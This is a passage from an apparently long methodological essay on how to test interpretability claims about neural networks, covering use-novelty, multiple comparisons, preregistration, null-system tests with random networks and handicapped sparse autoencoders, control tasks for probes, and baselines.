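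The philosopher John Worrall therefore asks whether the researcher used the result to build the hypothesis. If she didn't, the result is use-novel, and the unopened file makes no difference. In later work, Worrall separates the core of a theory from details that the core leaves open (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). Here the core claim is that the direction tracks some concept a person can name. The researcher used the 20 texts to work out which concept it is, so they support "apologies" only if there is independent reason to believe the core claim. The ten correct guesses support both "apologies" and the core claim.

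Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the researcher is certain to find the right label from the 20 texts if the direction tracks a nameable concept. If it doesn't, she still has a 90% chance of finding a label that fits them, because people are good at seeing themes. The likelihood ratio for the core claim is then only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Now suppose a correct label leads to the right choice of text in 90% of pairs, and a useless one in 50%. The probability of ten correct guesses out of ten is about 0.35 with the correct label and 0.001 with the useless one, a ratio of about 357.

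Worrall's test requires knowing how somebody arrived at a hypothesis, which can be hard to establish. For example, Worrall and the philosopher Ronald Giere disagreed about whether the wave theory of light's account of light passing a straight edge, as Fresnel developed it, was use-novel.

Mayo argues that novelty matters only when it is a sign of severity. A hypothesis can pass a severe test on the same data used to form it. If a teacher calculates a class's average score from the full list of scores, she bases her claim on the data, but the claim could not fit the data if it were false. Likewise, if the researcher checked every text in a collection and found the direction active on exactly those that contain an apology, her claim about that collection would be secure, even though she based it on the same texts. A fresh test can also be weak. If every apology in the ten pairs contains the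 word "sorry", she can't tell from her guesses whether the direction responds to apologies or just to that word.

John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was imaginary. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and he held that this reason provides the extra support. Someone who proposed in advance that a direction tracks apologies might, for example, have noticed that steering along it makes a model apologise. The philosopher Colin Howson added that a more specific hypothesis starts out less probable, so a good fit has to raise its probability further to make it credible. "This direction tracks apologies", for instance, is more specific than "this direction tracks something nameable".

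Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. In our case, Penny writes her label after reading the 20 original texts and then predicts the rest, while Annie reads everything first. If both write "apologies", the evidence supports their labels equally. But Annie might have written "apologies, except in legal letters, and also recipes with lemons", adding a clause for each awkward text. That label would be overfitted and would probably fail on new texts. Readers can discount such a label if they see it, but if they see only a perfect score, it matters that Penny's label succeeded on texts she had not read.

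This seems the best answer for interpretability. Someone who knew everything about a label and the search that produced it would learn nothing more from whether the prediction came first, but no reader of a paper knows that much. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, likewise argue that prediction is valuable because real scientists have incomplete knowledge. Successful predictions can also support the procedure behind them. In an example by Patrick Maher, someone who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses probably has a reliable method, but reciting the results afterwards is no evidence of one. Similarly, if an automatic labeller does well on fresh texts for thousands of directions, there is some reason to trust its next label. That trust should shrink if many people were trying, because the more people guess coin tosses, the more likely it is that one of them succeeds by luck.

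### Fitting a result by accident

A single team can unintentionally produce the same effect as a crowd of guessers by analysing its data in many ways. Researchers have to choose layers, components, prompts, metrics and thresholds, and they often choose after seeing some of the results.

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) show how much such choices matter in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied calculations that go wrong because a language model writes one wrong sign, such as a minus instead of a plus. They found the late layers that push the model towards the sign it writes, then subtracted a "minus" direction there to see whether the model would switch signs. They fixed their main choices in advance, but their figures show what a less careful team could have reported by choosing afterwards.

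For Phi-4, one of their five main models, they selected layers 37 and 39 from a first batch of data. Once they had all the data, layer 34 stood out too. A team that had not fixed its choice in advance could have switched to whichever layer suited its explanation. It could also have chosen between components within a layer, such as attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

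The choice of prompts mattered even more. On new problems where Llama-3.3-70B had wrongly written a minus, the intervention reversed the sign in 13 of 14 calculus problems but in only 42 of 121 algebra problems about determinants. A team can also choose which result to emphasize. The paper reports results for all ten combinations of model and task, but its abstract leads with the highest rate, the 13 of 14.

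The choice of metric could reverse the conclusion. One metric is how far the intervention reduces the model's preference for the sign it wrote, and another is how often the sign changes. On determinants, Phi-4 had the largest average reduction of the five models but the lowest rate of changed signs, about 3%, because its initial preferences were so strong that even a large reduction rarely overturned them. Mistral-Small's average reduction was about a thirteenth of Phi-4's, but 34% of its signs changed.

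Choices of threshold and setting also leave room to fit an explanation after seeing the results. Subtracting the direction at one layer of Phi-4 changed at most 4 of 146 signs at strengths up to 3. At a strength of 12, on a different set of problems, it changed 12 of 57. A researcher could call the model resistant based on the first result or steerable based on the second.

Suppose a team tries five layers, three prompt sets and four metrics, which makes 60 analyses. The method it is testing doesn't work, but each analysis has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. If the analyses are independent, the probability of at least one false success is

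1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, three of the 60 would succeed. Real analyses usually overlap because neighbouring layers contain much the same information, and this usually lowers the probability that at least one succeeds. If all 60 always gave the same answer, that probability would be only 5%. Running just one analysis doesn't avoid the problem if the team picks it after looking at the data, because different data might have led the team to pick another.

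This problem also occurs in other sciences. The encyclopedia describes a study that compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Similarly, brain-scan analyses that did not correct for multiple comparisons have found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

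### Scoring a tool on what it was trained to do

Automatic training can fit a tool to a measure more thoroughly than any analyst could. A low reconstruction error shows that a sparse autoencoder's training succeeded, but not that the directions it learned correspond to anything the model uses or that their labels are right.

Testing on fresh activations does not solve this. It can show that the SAE hasn't merely memorised its training data, but the score still measures the quantity that training optimised. Optimising a measure can also make it a worse indicator of what people wanted it to track. For example, the two halves of a natural language autoencoder could in principle develop a private code in which misleading descriptions still allow accurate reconstruction. A better test uses a task that played no part in training, such as finding a model's flaw. The training measure is enough only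 when it is exactly what the user wants, as reconstruction error might be for someone who only needs to compress activations.

### Remedies and their costs

The most basic protection is to set aside some data at the start and test the finished claim on them once. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose their layers, direction and pass marks, and kept 2,253 others for testing. The side effect was much larger in the second batch. On determinant problems, the intervention spoiled 4 of the 33 minus signs that Google's Gemma had written correctly in the first batch, but 70 of 93 in the second. The researchers explain that they had picked the correct answers in the first batch to help find the layers, not at random.

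Holding data back leaves less for discovery, and when the relevant cases are rare, too few may remain for a good test. Thirteen successes out of 14 give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 66% to almost 100%. Holding data back also protects less if researchers later mix the two sets. Subtracting the minus direction changed 14 of 20 wrong plus signs from Mistral-Small in the first batch but only 7 of 18 in the second. Agarwal and colleagues pooled these results and used the total to revise their view of how Mistral works. They defend pooling because they had fixed the direction before scoring the new cases. But they had used the first batch to help choose the layers and direction, so by Worrall's standard it can't independently test those choices.

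Held-out data also usually share the confounds of the original data. Devbunova's standard probe would probably have done well on any number of new benchmark questions and ordinary requests, because the two would still have differed in format.

Researchers can restrict their own choices further through preregistration, which means writing down the prediction, the planned analysis and the result that would count as failure before the test. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tests a prediction about a geometric property of SAE directions in Gemma. Under its rule, a prediction was corroborated only if the whole confidence interval lay above a threshold fixed in advance, and the test was inconclusive if the interval included the threshold. The result was the opposite of the prediction, and under the rule it could not be redescribed as a success. Agarwal and colleagues report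 that 23 of their 29 registered checks passed, and they disclose the six failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, adds a separate category for predictions that could not be scored because a measurement or intervention was invalid. Without this category, a team might be tempted to count such predictions as passes.

Preregistration takes effort. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites a survey in which researchers reported more stress and longer projects but still recommended it. Some economists see little point in preregistration when an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because high costs normally discourage people from trying one analysis after another. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) replies that low costs make it more necessary, since nothing else then limits how many analyses people try. That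 seems right for interpretability too, because researchers can rerun many analyses on an open model in an afternoon.

A dated prediction doesn't prove that the result was still unknown. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers her evidence, fits her theory to it and then publicly "predicts" the same result. This is easier to do when experiments are quick and easy to run. A rule registered in advance can also narrow a claim in ways that readers overlook. Agarwal and colleagues had decided in advance to leave out errors where the sign's lead peaked in the earliest layers. In the new determinant problems, this excluded 48 of the 73 wrong minus signs that Qwen-2.5-72B produced, so the reported success rate of 6 out of 25 covers only about a third of them.

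Even an honest prediction can influence how people read the results. The physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out that when a theorist makes a true prediction, the experimenter knows what result to expect. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that data that a theory was fitted to afterwards may therefore be less likely to have been manipulated. Blind scoring deals with part of the problem. Whether "I wish I had called" counts as an apology is a matter of judgement, and a scorer who knows the direction was active may be more inclined to say yes. So the person or model applying the label should see the text but not the direction's activity. This requires a separate scorer and some preparation, and it doesn't help if the texts are badly chosen. Auditors can also examine whole models without knowing which behaviour someone has planted.

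Finally, researchers can correct for the number of analyses. The simplest way is to divide the 5% threshold by that number, so each of the 60 analyses has to reach about 0.08%. The chance of any false success then stays at or below 5%, even if the analyses overlap. But real effects become harder to detect. An analysis that would detect an effect 80% of the time at the usual threshold detects it only about 29% of the time at the stricter one, and getting back to 80% takes about 2.2 times as much data. The correction also works only if the count includes abandoned analyses. It reduces false successes caused by chance, but not those caused by confounds, which can make all 60 analyses succeed for the same wrong reason.

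### Whether deep networks see as people do

Research on vision shows that a claim can predict held-out data very well without having been severely tested. Many researchers compare deep neural networks with people by checking how well the networks predict people's responses or brain activity when they see images. Some have concluded from good predictions that the networks recognise objects in much the same way as people. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) object in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that such claims have rarely faced tests that could show them to be false. A network with many adjustable parameters can solve the same task in many ways.

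Mayo's *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and networks learn to sort objects by how their parts are arranged, without being told the rule. Both do well on new objects with the same arrangements. The experimenters then keep the parts but change the arrangement, for example by moving the top part below the other. People now put the object in a different category, but the networks don't. The networks had apparently learned to recognise the parts, which had been enough to sort every earlier object.

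Testing on more held-out items of the original kind would not have revealed this, because parts and arrangement always went together in them. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues add in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a reply to critics, that networks with different architectures and training goals predict human data about equally well. A good prediction score therefore can't show which of these networks, if any, works like human vision.

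Love and Mok (2023) accuse Bowers and colleagues of preferring toy models that pass a checklist of laboratory findings to networks that can recognise objects. Requiring models to recognise objects is reasonable, since a theory of vision must eventually explain how people recognise photographs. But a model can meet this requirement without recognising objects the way people do. Bowers and colleagues also deny wanting to abandon deep networks. They want researchers to change the networks' training and design until the networks pass controlled experiments, while continuing to develop other models.

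Bowers gives a newer example in a comment on Mayo's post. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, predicted withheld data better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers's group changed the tasks, it could often recall 256 digits correctly, whereas people manage about seven. A journal editor declined to publish the criticism, partly on the grounds that Centaur's creators had acknowledged that it was not a theory and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. That defence works if the claim is only that Centaur predicts behaviour in familiar experiments, but not if the claim is that it remembers things as people do. Bowers and colleagues also say reviewers often ask for models that resemble people and regard failures as insufficient for publication. If they are right, the published record will make the resemblance look stronger than it is.

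### Exploratory work

Researchers can still look at data without a hypothesis. Somebody has to read the 20 texts before anyone can suggest "apologies" or register it as a prediction. Agarwal and colleagues likewise needed a first batch to find out where to intervene. Douglas and Magnus consider accommodation important in generating theories, because known facts limit which explanations are worth considering.

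An exploratory finding doesn't have to meet the standard for a tested claim, as long as its authors call it exploratory. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out that this label protects the finding. A surprise that researchers report as a surprise, and then confirm in a registered follow-up, is more credible than one they present as if they had expected it.

The discovery of argon, for example, seemed to threaten Mendeleev's periodic table, which had no place for it, so chemists added a column. By itself, this could have been an excuse to save the table, but the new column implied that there were other gases of the same kind, and chemists soon found neon.

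## Testing a method on systems that have nothing to find

Researchers can check whether their method would find something in any system by applying it to one with nothing of the relevant kind to find. Registering a prediction stops them from fitting their explanation to the result, but it doesn't test for this problem. In 2009, neuroscientists put the dead salmon mentioned earlier in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time identified parts of its brain as predictive of the emotional situations in the photographs.

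*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem and gives a small demonstration. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and averages the activations for each sentence. Several patterns in these averages correlate with whether the review is positive, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance, even though the network was never trained. The demonstration deliberately doesn't correct for multiple analyses, so the correlations are easy to dismiss. The probe's success is harder to explain away, because even a random network's activations depend on the words in the review.

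### How the test works

A null system is a model or component known to lack the structure that a method is supposed to find. The appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with null systems into a statistical test:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Run the whole analysis on the real network and record its score.
3. Build B null systems and run the same analysis on each of them.
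4. Count the null systems that score at least as high as the real network.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the real network doesn't differ from the null systems in any way that affects the score, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores, so the probability that it comes first is 1/(B + 1). Adding 1 to the count also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of runs could justify.

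Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 80% accuracy, and the same analysis of 20 random networks gives between 68% and 76%. The p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the random networks had reached 81%, the p-value would have been 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the p-value can be as low as 0.0099, and it stays below 0.05 even if four of them reach 80%.

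The size of the gap between the trained network and the random ones has to appear next to the p-value, which doesn't measure it. If all 20 random networks had scored between 79% and 79.5%, the p-value would still be 0.048, but the trained network would be ahead by only half a point or so.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If researchers try 12 layers of the real network and report the best score, they also have to try 12 layers of each null system and take the best score from each. Otherwise they are comparing the best of 12 scores from the real network with a single score from each null system.

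### Choosing a null system

The null system has to lack the structure the method is meant to find but should otherwise resemble the real system. The features the two systems share determine which rival explanation the test can exclude.

| Null system | What it keeps | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture, the input texts and the analysis | The score comes from the input or the analysis, not from anything the network learned |
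| Random layers with trained word embeddings | Also what training stored about each word by itself | The information was already in the embeddings |
| One re-randomised block of layers | The rest of the trained network | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | The distances and angles between activations | Any set of axes would do as well as the network's own neurons |
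| Shuffled labels | The activations themselves | The probe is flexible enough to fit any labels, or was lucky |
| A partly trained copy | Whatever the network learned early on | The structure was there before the ability it is supposed to explain |

(A word embedding is the list of numbers with which the network represents a word before the first layer processes it.)

Whether a null system is suitable depends on the claim being tested. Rotating the activations, for example, can't test whether a linear probe has found anything. If R is the rotation, h an activation and w the probe's direction, then (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h, so a probe with direction Rw gets exactly the same scores on the rotated activations as the original probe did before the rotation. But rotation is a good test of the claim that a *particular neuron* represents something, because it mixes all the neurons.

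Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels doesn't show whether it detects the intended property or something correlated with it. Devbunova's standard probe for evaluation awareness mostly detected benchmark format. Shuffling the labels would have broken their connection with both format and testing, so the probe would have easily beaten one trained on shuffled labels despite this problem.

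The amount of computation also varies. Shuffling labels or rotating stored activations takes little, but testing an SAE may require training a separate SAE for each null system. In the experiments described below, training one takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so training twenty would take ten days.

### Saliency maps and control tasks

Interpretability researchers used null systems before large language models existed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that supposedly matter most to a network's answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that these maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Randomising the weights removes everything the network learned, so a map that stays the same afterwards can't be a good guide to what it learned.

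For probes, the worry was that a flexible enough probe might learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag.

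They define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with an additional layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On another task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, this kind of probe scored 92.3% on the real version and slightly higher, 93.0%, on the random one.

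Hewitt and Liang reduced memorisation by cutting the additional layer from 1,000 units to 10. Accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real ones stayed at 97.2%. Control tasks can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may do better only because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

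Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random tags, has a weakness. To solve the control task, a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag, so a high control score may mean that the activations identify words clearly, not that the probe has a large memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) met this problem with a new kind of probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random tags. Selectivity ranked it as the worst of the probes tested, although other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that random tags can't already be recovered from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to describe the labels given the activations, so a probe gets a worse score if it is complicated or slow to learn.

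Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes with very clear results. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes probes for parity, a task with two possible answers. The real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes trained on shuffled labels were right between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time, a difference that memorisation can't explain.

When the data have more structure, one control may not be enough. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control assigns each position a random label to measure how much a probe could achieve from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the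 same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, so they must detect something besides position. The average margin in AUROC was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the probe detects the intended property. A probe that picked up benchmark format instead would also be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates what selectivity shows when it describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property in question.

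### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs are trained without labels, so researchers can't run a control by shuffling labels, but they can train an SAE on a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on each model with its trained weights, with its weights from before training, and with random weights that matched the trained ones in average size and spread. In one version, they randomised everything except the embeddings.

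They then sampled 100 directions from each SAE and had a language model label each one in the usual way. Next, the model received the label and some texts with marked words, and had to decide whether the marks showed where the direction was active. If it decides correctly, the label describes well when the direction is active.

The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while in the smaller models the trained version had a clearer lead. As a control that should fail, the researchers also fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word's embedding. Labels for that version scored close to chance, so the scoring method does detect a complete absence of structure, but it doesn't detect that a model is untrained.

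The random networks seem to score well because their labels describe very simple things. A direction that is active only on the word "sorry", for example, is easy to label, and its activity is easy to predict. Heap and colleagues also made a simple measurement of how widely each direction's activity spreads over different words. In the trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if these layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks it was generally lower and didn't increase in this way, a difference that the standard score didn't show.

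Some algebra shows why a random network can have anything to label. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, plus noise:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions, and z is a long list that contains mostly zeros. Now multiply x by a random matrix W, as a layer of a random network does:

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The list z is unchanged, with the same few entries active, and only the directions have moved, from D to WD. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find structure that was already in the text. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications, but in small simulations a random network with such steps preserved this structure and perhaps sharpened it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in language models.

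The SAEs may therefore be describing the random networks correctly, but a good label score isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the model *learned*. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs get more from trained models than from random ones. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title emphasizes the metrics instead. They also cite work on networks that process chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't correspond to anything rare and easily separable in the input, so a random network has less structure to pass on.

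### What a random network gets from its input

A network with random weights has no learned structure, but its activations still carry information from its input, so "nothing to find" is slightly misleading. Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve everything about a sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much this matters by running its test on three probing tasks, each with 100 null systems. One task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 sentences and a trained BERT. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks used as null systems. Another task was identifying parts of speech, where only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.

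The third task is to predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations for its name. Researchers had found that a linear probe can do this, and some took it as a sign that the model has a map of the world. In Pythia-160m, the embeddings of the place names already account for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. When the embeddings pass through random layers, the figure falls to about 38% by the last layer. The result for the last layers of the trained model is about 25 standard deviations higher than that, so training certainly added something. But anyone who compared the trained layers only with guessing would also credit them with the geographic information already in the embeddings.

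A layer that does no better than the random networks may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, most of which comes from the words themselves and survives the random layers. With this probe and this amount of data, the sentiment test couldn't distinguish BERT's contribution from what the words already provide, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. There was an upward trend in the later layers, which a larger test might confirm.

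How much a tie with a random network matters depends on the claim. If someone only wants to know whether sentiment is present in the activations, or wants a detector that works, it doesn't matter where the information came from. If the claim is that the model has developed a representation of sentiment, the evidence has to be a gain over the random network, and here that gain was too small to detect.

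### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the model, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. The paper also tested SAEs on artificial data with a known right answer.

To make the artificial data, they generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to form each activation. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each a dictionary of the right size and setting how many directions it used at a time. An SAE that works should recover the original 3,200 directions.

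In the easier version, every direction was equally common. Three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good, but they recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

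So an SAE can reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions. This part of the study is evidence about the SAEs themselves as well as how people score them, because the right directions existed and three designs failed to find them. But it is only a model of the real problem. The directions occurred independently of each other, which is unlikely in a language model. They were also crowded, with 20 active at a time in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that the researchers trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B typically used 160 directions in 2,304 dimensions. The researchers also tested the designs on a separate benchmark with more realistic correlations, and TopK again did best.

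Nobody knows the right directions for real activations, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three deliberately weakened versions. An SAE's encoder computes how active each direction is, and its decoder contains the directions.

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and stay that way. Only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move a little, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
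- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide when each direction is active are random. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.

They judged all versions on the measures that researchers commonly use to show that an SAE has found something meaningful. In the summary of the results, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the others on how well labels predict activity, 0.69 against 0.72 on how well the single best direction detects a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. An edit might swap parts of the activation for "Paris" with parts of the one for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

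Each pair uses whichever handicapped version scored best on that measure, so the pairs don't show that a single random SAE nearly equals a trained one on everything. The full results for the BatchTopK design, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, vary more across measures.

| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
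| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Among the handicapped versions, the one that was best at detecting concepts was the worst at editing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure across two models and three layers, with three training runs per version. The fully trained SAE was significantly ahead in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for concept detection and in 20 for editing, though its lead was often small.

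An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. One handicapped SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and detected concepts at exactly the chance rate, but it still scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAEs for that model scored only 0.53. Most of the close results for editing come from Llama-3-8B and from a later layer of Gemma, where no version did much better than an edit that does nothing. Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, because both the trained and the soft-frozen SAEs scored well above 0.5 there.

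The handicapped SAEs may not all be true null systems. The label score depends only on when a direction is active, which the encoder determines. In the two versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder learned freely, so it isn't surprising that their directions were active on sensible groups of texts. The frozen encoder is a fairer null for this measure. Only about 30% of its directions scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90. The label score can therefore distinguish learned activity from random activity, at least in this case.

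The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. Suppose a direction starts at w₀, and f is a direction that the model really uses, at right angles to w₀. Training can turn the first into

0.8w₀ + 0.6f

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues put the chance that a soft-frozen SAE can reach an arbitrary true direction at below 10⁻³¹⁵. But that is the chance of an exact match, and a partial match may be enough to edit a fact. They partly answer this objection by requiring a similarity of at least 0.95, which limits the match with f to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the concept detection score from 0.66 to 0.64.

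They also consider the objection that testing single directions is unfair because SAEs might represent concepts with groups of directions. When they used the five best directions for each concept, the strongest handicapped version was still only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAE. They add that if only groups of directions had a meaning, researchers could no longer label single directions and steer with them, which is the main use of SAEs.

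The concept-detection result seems to undermine its metric the most. The test searches the SAE's 73,728 directions for the one that best separates two categories, such as positive and negative reviews. With so many to choose from, even a dictionary of random directions contains one that works nearly as well as the best learned one. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned a direction that represents sentiment.

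Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general. The results don't show that the directions in a fully trained SAE are meaningless. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three handicapped versions alongside it and report the gap for each measure separately. A design that clearly beat all three would have better evidence than most SAEs have now.

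### Corrupted answers and ceilings

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and corrupt the answers that a method is supposed to recover. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method called property inference. Psychologists have compiled lists of the properties that people associate with things, for example that a dog has fur. If a simple model can predict these properties from a word's embedding, researchers often conclude that the embedding contains that knowledge.

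Researchers used BERT's embeddings to predict the properties of 541 concepts in a well-known list, and the predictions scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out how high a score was possible, they used the same procedure to predict the list from itself. This scored only 0.27, because each concept has just a few of the 2,526 possible properties, so 0.25 is close to the maximum.

Abdelhalim and colleagues then shuffled the properties, keeping only features such as how many entries were empty. They write that the shuffled lists scored nearly as high as the real ones, but their figures don't support this.

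| List | Real properties | Shuffled | Random numbers | Ceiling for real properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The shuffled scores are between a third and two fifths of the real ones. Shuffling gives a much better null than random numbers because it shows how much of the score comes from the shape of the list. The real properties still score clearly higher, so the embeddings seem to contain something about them.

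Other controls give better support for the researchers' doubts. When they replaced the correct category of each thing with a random one, so that a dog might no longer count as an animal, the score on the first list only fell from 0.25 to 0.23. That score is therefore very weak evidence about whether BERT's embeddings represent categories. The drop may be small partly because categories make up only a small share of the properties, but that is also a reason not to use the total score to test for them. The researchers also replaced the ratings in the third list with differences in word length, and the method predicted these well too. This needn't be a false result, because word length may really be recoverable from embeddings, but it shows that successful prediction isn't by itself a sign of knowledge about meaning.

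Attention maps show how strongly a network connects each word to the others, and people often read them as pictures of grammar. When the same researchers shuffled the embeddings or swapped the positions of words, the maps still looked linguistically structured. So, as with saliency maps, a person's impression that the picture made sense was a poor test.

### Why beating a null system is a low bar

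A method that claims to show what a network learned has a serious problem if it does no better on that network than on a random one. Doing better is only weak evidence that the method works. Similarly, the likelihood ratio of 11 million against random guessing in the earlier example hardly affected the comparison with a transcript reader. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the test a low bar, partly because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can fit the same evidence, and all of them may pass the test.

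For example, the translation neuron from earlier determines whether a model writes the masculine "el", and it might respond either to doctors or to men. A network with random weights would almost certainly have no neuron that controls the article so precisely, so the finding would easily pass a test against 100 random networks, with a p-value of 0.0099. It would pass just as easily whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, so the result wouldn't show whether the model is biased.

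A more useful null system would have learned everything except the bias. Researchers could train a second model on the same kind of sentences, but with equal numbers of women and men among the doctors and among everyone else. That model would still have to learn Spanish grammar, so it might well develop a neuron for male gender, but its training data would not teach it to treat doctors as men. If a method for finding bias reported the same kind of neuron in the second model, its report about the first would be very weak evidence of bias. This test is practical for a small translation model, but for a large language model it would mean paying for a second training run, and researchers would first have to know which pattern to remove from the data.

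## Comparing a method with simpler ways to the same answer

A method can beat every null system and still tell people nothing they couldn't have found out more simply. Suppose a tool reads a model's activations and names the topic of the conversation. It is right 95% of the time on a trained network and 50% of the time on random ones, so it has picked up something the network learned. But anyone could have named the topic by reading the conversation. Comparing the tool with a baseline, a simpler method for the same task, shows how much people could have found out without it.

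The transcript reader in the example with ten models was an imaginary baseline. Real baselines have often done surprisingly well.

### Gain and added information

The obvious measure is the gain over the baseline:

gain = method's score − baseline's score

A method with no gain can still be useful if it succeeds where the baseline fails. Suppose auditors examine 100 models with planted behaviours. Reading transcripts reveals 70 of the behaviours and a tool reveals 60, so the gain is −10. If the tool's 60 are all among the reader's 70, the tool is useless to anyone who has read the transcripts. But if the reader missed 15 of them, auditors who use both can find 85. This is a different quantity:

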